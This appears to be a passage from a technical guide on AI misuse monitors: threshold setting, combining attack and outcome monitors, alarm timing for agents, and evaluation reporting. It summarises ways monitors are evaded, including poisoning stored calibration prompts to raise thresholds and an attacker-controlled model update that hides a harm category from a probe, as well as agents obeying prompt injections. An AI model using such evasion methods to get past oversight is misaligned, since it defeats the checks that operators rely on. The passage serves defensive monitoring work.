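Combining monitors worked better in *Constitutional Classifiers++* than in Karne's test, possibly because both the probe and the classifier could use the response. The attacks and training data also differed. Adding a response monitor to Karne's test, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, would show how much of the difference comes from seeing the response.

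## How should an operator set thresholds and respond to each alarm?

In most systems, the outcome monitor should decide what to block. The pressure monitor is more useful for choosing which outputs need a stricter check and which accounts a person should review. An operator can design such a system in four steps:

1. Name the harm to prevent, and estimate how much worse it is than wrongly blocking a harmless request.
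2. Decide which monitor may block, and which may only log a request or pass it to a reviewer.
3. Set each threshold using harmless requests from the operator's own traffic.
4. Test the whole system on attacks labelled by whether they worked.

The last two steps need repeating whenever the protected model or a monitor changes.

### Naming the harm

Suppose a company runs an e-mail agent and worries that it will send customer data to strangers. "Stop customer data from going to an unapproved address" is a better goal for the monitor than "detect prompt injections", because the agent may ignore an injection and could also leak the data by mistake. A program can check part of the better goal by comparing every recipient with a list of approved addresses, whether or not anyone attacked the agent.

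Once operators have named the harm, they also know what the test results have to establish. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer whose testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then uses that estimate to model how much the AI assistant would help someone cause harm, which a detection rate alone doesn't show.

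The cost of the harm determines how sure the operator has to be before blocking. Let p be the probability that an output is bad, H the cost of letting a bad output through and B the cost of blocking a sound one. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H).

If letting a bad output through does 50 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one, the operator should block any output whose probability of being bad is above 1/51, or about 2%. The ratio will be a rough guess, but even that can rule out some designs.

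### Two monitors in the worked example

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, the pressure monitor flagged 101 of the 300 compromised outputs. Suppose the operator adds an outcome monitor that catches 80% of compromised outputs and flags 0.2% of sound ones. It would catch 240 of the 300 and would also flag about 199 of the 99,700 sound outputs.

If the two monitors miss bad outputs independently, about 40 of the 300 get past both (199 × 0.2). If the pressure monitor also misses every bad output that the outcome monitor misses, 60 get through and the pressure monitor adds nothing. The actual number depends on how strongly their misses are correlated.

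Even with a more favourable overlap, the pressure monitor could not catch all 60 bad outputs that the outcome monitor misses. If the outcome monitor misses 20% of each kind of bad output, 20 of those 60 occurred without an attack. The pressure monitor flags only one of the 100 bad outputs that occurred without an attack, so at least 19 of the 20 would still get through.

The operator also has to decide how to combine the alarms. The table assumes that the monitors make their mistakes independently. The last two rows also assume that lowering the outcome monitor's threshold would make it catch 95% of compromised outputs and flag 2% of sound ones.

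| Rule for blocking | Bad outputs blocked | Sound outputs blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure alarm | 101 | 1,709 | 5.6% |
| Outcome alarm | 240 | 199 | 55% |
| Either alarm | 260 | 1,905 | 12% |
| Both alarms | 81 | 3 | 96% |
| Outcome alarm, with the lower threshold only after a pressure alarm | 255 | 230 | 53% |
| Outcome alarm, with the lower threshold for every request | 285 | 1,994 | 13% |

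Blocking an output when either alarm fires stops 20 more bad outputs than the outcome monitor does alone, but it also blocks 1,706 more sound ones. About 719 of those are responses to failed attacks. Losing such a response may not matter if the user was attempting a jailbreak, but the victim of a prompt injection loses a sound response, such as a summary. The other 987 are responses to ordinary requests.

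Blocking an output only when both alarms fire produces just 84 blocks, nearly all of them correct, but lets 219 bad outputs through. This rule is too weak to protect users by itself. It's better suited to triggering actions that would do a lot of damage if taken by mistake, such as automatically cutting off an agent's access to company systems.

Lowering the outcome threshold only after a pressure alarm is a better compromise. It blocks 15 more bad outputs than the outcome monitor alone and just 31 more sound ones, because the stricter check applies to only 1,810 requests. An operator who can tolerate about 2,000 wrongly blocked outputs would do better to lower the threshold for every request. In this example, that stops 25 more bad outputs than blocking on either alarm, with slightly more false alarms.

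The 96% figure holds only if the outcome monitor flags responses to failed attacks as rarely as it flags other sound outputs, but a refusal that quotes the attack could easily set it off. If the outcome monitor flagged the responses to 10% of the failed attacks that the pressure monitor flags, the two alarms would fire together about 155 times, and only 52% of those outputs would be bad. The operator therefore needs to measure the outcome monitor's false-positive rate on failed attacks separately.

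### A response for each combination of alarms

| Pressure alarm | Outcome alarm | In the example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 84 requests, 81 with bad outputs | Block the output or action, save the record and send it to a reviewer at once |
| No | Yes | 355 requests, 159 with bad outputs | Withhold the output and try again, or ask the user to confirm the action. Look for an ordinary mistake as well as a missed attack |
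| Yes | No | 1,726 requests, 20 with bad outputs | Apply the lower outcome threshold. If the output passes, deliver it and log the attempt |
| No | No | 97,835 requests, 40 with bad outputs | Deliver the output, and review a random sample |

When only the pressure monitor raises an alarm, there are about 84 sound outputs for every bad one. Blocking all of them is worthwhile only if a bad output does more than 84 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a sound one. After the stricter outcome check, only about 5 of 1,680 outputs still count as bad, which raises the ratio to about 330. A company worried about help with biological weapons might still block at that ratio, but a shop whose chatbot sometimes goes off topic shouldn't.

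The operator should attribute a logged attempt to whoever wrote the attack. For a prompt injection, that is the sender of the e-mail or the owner of the web page, so restricting the user's account would punish the victim.

A random sample of unflagged requests is a necessary check, but it won't find rare failures quickly. With 40 bad outputs among 97,835, a sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. Reviewing requests that scored just below the threshold may find more, although the injections that Biswas's detectors missed had scores close to zero. User complaints and records of what an agent changed can reveal some of the failures that these reviews miss.

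Logging should keep working when someone turns blocking off, for example to test the model or serve a trusted customer. The operator should also check that the monitors are running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered those platforms. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded that other, similar problems were more likely to exist.

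### Setting thresholds on real traffic

To set a threshold, the operator chooses a tolerable false-positive rate α, scores a set C of harmless requests and finds the score that only that share of them exceed:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of s(x), over all x in C,

where s(x) is the monitor's score for request x. With 1,000 harmless requests and a target of 1%, the threshold lies just below the ten highest scores.

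The harmless requests used to set a threshold have to resemble the ones the monitor will check. Tehabsim and colleagues set one jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the protected model. An operator who expected 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless requests would have received between 11,600 and 27,200.

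Resetting the thresholds using prompts from real users gave better control of false alarms, but the detectors then missed most attacks of some types. Their earlier high detection rates had therefore depended partly on flagging too many harmless prompts.

A low target false-alarm rate also requires a large sample of sound outputs. If the outcome monitor should flag 0.2% of sound outputs, a sample of 1,000 has only two above the threshold, so where the threshold falls depends mostly on chance. A sample of 10,000 has about 20, and the real rate could still easily be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%.

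An operator who blocks a prompt when any of several alarms fires needs a stricter threshold for each alarm. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), three signals that each flagged 5% of harmless prompts together flagged about 14%. The operator can keep the combined rate within 5% on the prompts used to set the thresholds by dividing that 5% equally among the three signals, which allows each about 1.7%.

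Some monitors can't reach a low false-positive rate without losing most of their recall. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. That leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Thresholds after a model update

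A probe reads the internal state of the protected model, so an update to that model can shift the probe's scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes so that they flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version and left the probes and thresholds unchanged.

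In ten of 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so an operator who watched only AUROC would have missed these changes. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but many more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold.

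After a model update, an operator can reset the threshold by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model. In all nine tests in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the false-positive rate back to its target without any new labels.

The stored prompts have to be free of attacks. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, ten may score above the threshold. If someone slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those become the ten, and the threshold rises above the scores of nearly all other attacks. When Shire and Kim poisoned 1% of the stored prompts in this way, the probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

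Ordinary traffic could cause the same problem by accident. In the worked example, 1% of requests are attacks, so an operator who set the threshold from unfiltered traffic could let most of those attacks through.

Testing an update on harmless prompts also can't reveal every problem. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and uses it to try to hide one category of harm from the probe. The attack succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, and neither AUROC nor a check on harmless prompts revealed it. A check on labelled harmful prompts from each category detected the attack, so the operator should also keep a set of those.

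### Alarms that come too early or too late

An alarm about an agent is useful only if someone can still act on it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) measures when alarms arrive, using about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some contain prompt injections, and others contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

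Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one 72-message example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, logs in with a stolen password at message 51 and sends the stolen data at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 14 counts as early and one at message 71 counts as late.

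The table shows when four monitors first raised an alarm about decomposition attacks. All four used Gemma 4, with thresholds set on separate harmless transcripts. They flagged between 8% and 13% of the harmless transcripts in the test.

| What the monitor judges | Early | In the window | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the whole conversation | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
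| Agent's latest action, without the conversation | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Suspicious passages from the conversation | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Late alarms were rare, and most poorly timed alarms came early. An early alarm can be justified. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details, two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason.

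Blocking on an early alarm would prevent the harm, but it would also interrupt conversations in which the agent was about to refuse. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues cut harmful transcripts just before the first harmful step and added a refusal. At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts ending in a refusal on most models. Gemma's conversation-intent monitor flagged 95% of them and gave the refusal message an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10.

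The operator is therefore better off treating an early alarm as a pressure alarm. They can log it, lower the outcome threshold and require the user's confirmation before the next irreversible action.

Prompt injections leave much less time. The median harm window was two messages: the agent's decision to obey and the tool call that carried it out. To prevent the damage, the software has to hold the tool call until the monitor returns a result.

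Holding every call would slow the agent. If each check took three seconds, a task with 20 calls would take an extra minute. The operator can instead hold only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or permanently deleting a file. Other actions can go ahead if the system keeps a way to reverse them.

The injection results also show why a pressure monitor is a poor choice for blocking. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contained an injection, even the harmless ones, in which the agent ignored it. Gemma's conversation-intent monitor had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, and its lowest achievable false-positive rate was 63%. When the same model judged the agent's actions instead, AUROC rose to 0.985. At a false-positive rate of at most 10%, its first alarm came inside the window for 95% of the injections that the agent obeyed.

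The benchmark is artificial, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real agents. Gemma 4 wrote nearly all of the agents' messages and made up the tool results that followed. A language model also marked where each window starts for the decomposition attacks. When a second model repeated this for 40 transcripts, it marked exactly the same message in 27.

Late alarms still have some value. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in its search for unauthorised access happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. By then it was too late to prevent the access, but the company could still notify the affected organisation and look for the cause.

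### Why failed attacks still matter

A failed attack is often one of several attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failed attempts from one account are a good reason for a person to review that account, even if every output was harmless.

Reviewing accounts can reveal misuse on a scale that no single conversation shows. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from a single customer. Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

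Account review requires the operator to keep records, which some customers don't allow. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product for customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain. The product looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. It only entered public beta in November 2026.

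Failed attacks also provide examples for training. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using flagged outputs to change Claude's training or system prompts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company also uses what it learns from stopping malicious operations to strengthen its safeguards, and sometimes shares the information with authorities and other companies.

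The operator should record whether each attack worked before adding it to the training data. Otherwise a classifier meant to detect compromised outputs could learn to flag every response to an attack, including refusals. The operator should also keep some recent attacks out of the training data and use them for testing. Attackers change their methods once they learn how a monitor works, so good results on older attacks are weak evidence that the monitor will catch new ones.

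### What an evaluation should report

A useful evaluation reports results at the thresholds the operator intends to use. It should include at least the following.

| What to report | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Recall on harmful requests that the protected model answers | Flagging a request that the model would refuse prevents no harmful answer |
| Separate results for attacks that work, attacks that fail and bad outputs without an attack | A single average can hide poor recall on the cases that cause harm |
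| Recall on types of attack that the monitor did not train on | New attacks may not resemble the training data |
| False positives on ordinary traffic and on difficult harmless cases | The cost of false alarms depends on what the operator's users ask for |
| Share of bad outputs that get past the whole system | Separate scores for each monitor don't show how much their misses overlap |
| Share of alarms that arrive before an irreversible action | A late alarm can't prevent the damage |

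The difficult harmless cases should include innocent questions in jailbreak language, legitimate security work, refusals, and documents with injections that the model ignored. If an outcome monitor flags a refusal or an ignored injection, that is a false alarm, because the model's output was sound. A pressure monitor is correct to flag ignored injections, so evaluators have to state which target they used.

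To test how well a monitor detects unfamiliar attacks, the evaluation should hold out whole attack categories from training, not just individual prompts. Guo and colleagues tested their exposure detector this way, and it caught 78.1% of attacks from categories it had not trained on. They also reported recall above 50% for each of the 40 attack methods. The lowest recall matters because an attacker can choose the method that the monitor detects least often.

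Predictions of success need separate results for each attack and model, because pooling them can make a useless predictor look good.

Precision and F1 from a benchmark can also mislead, because both depend on the base rate, the share of transcripts that are harmful. Pramod and colleagues' injection test had 1,881 harmful transcripts and 853 harmless ones. On that test, a monitor that caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts and flagged 10% of the harmless ones would have a precision of about 96%. If only one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would fall to about 1%.

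The evaluation also needs enough successful attacks. If a monitor catches 80 of 100, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 71% to 87%, but if it catches 16 of 20, the interval widens to about 58% to 92%. If a model obeys 2% of attacks, getting 100 successes takes about 5,000 attempts. That is expensive, but automated attacks cost much less than human testers.

Finally, the operator should count how many distinct scores the monitor produces. When Pramod and colleagues left a reasoning mode switched on, one monitor used up its output limit before it wrote a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500 without any error message. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, which an operator could have noticed without labelled examples.
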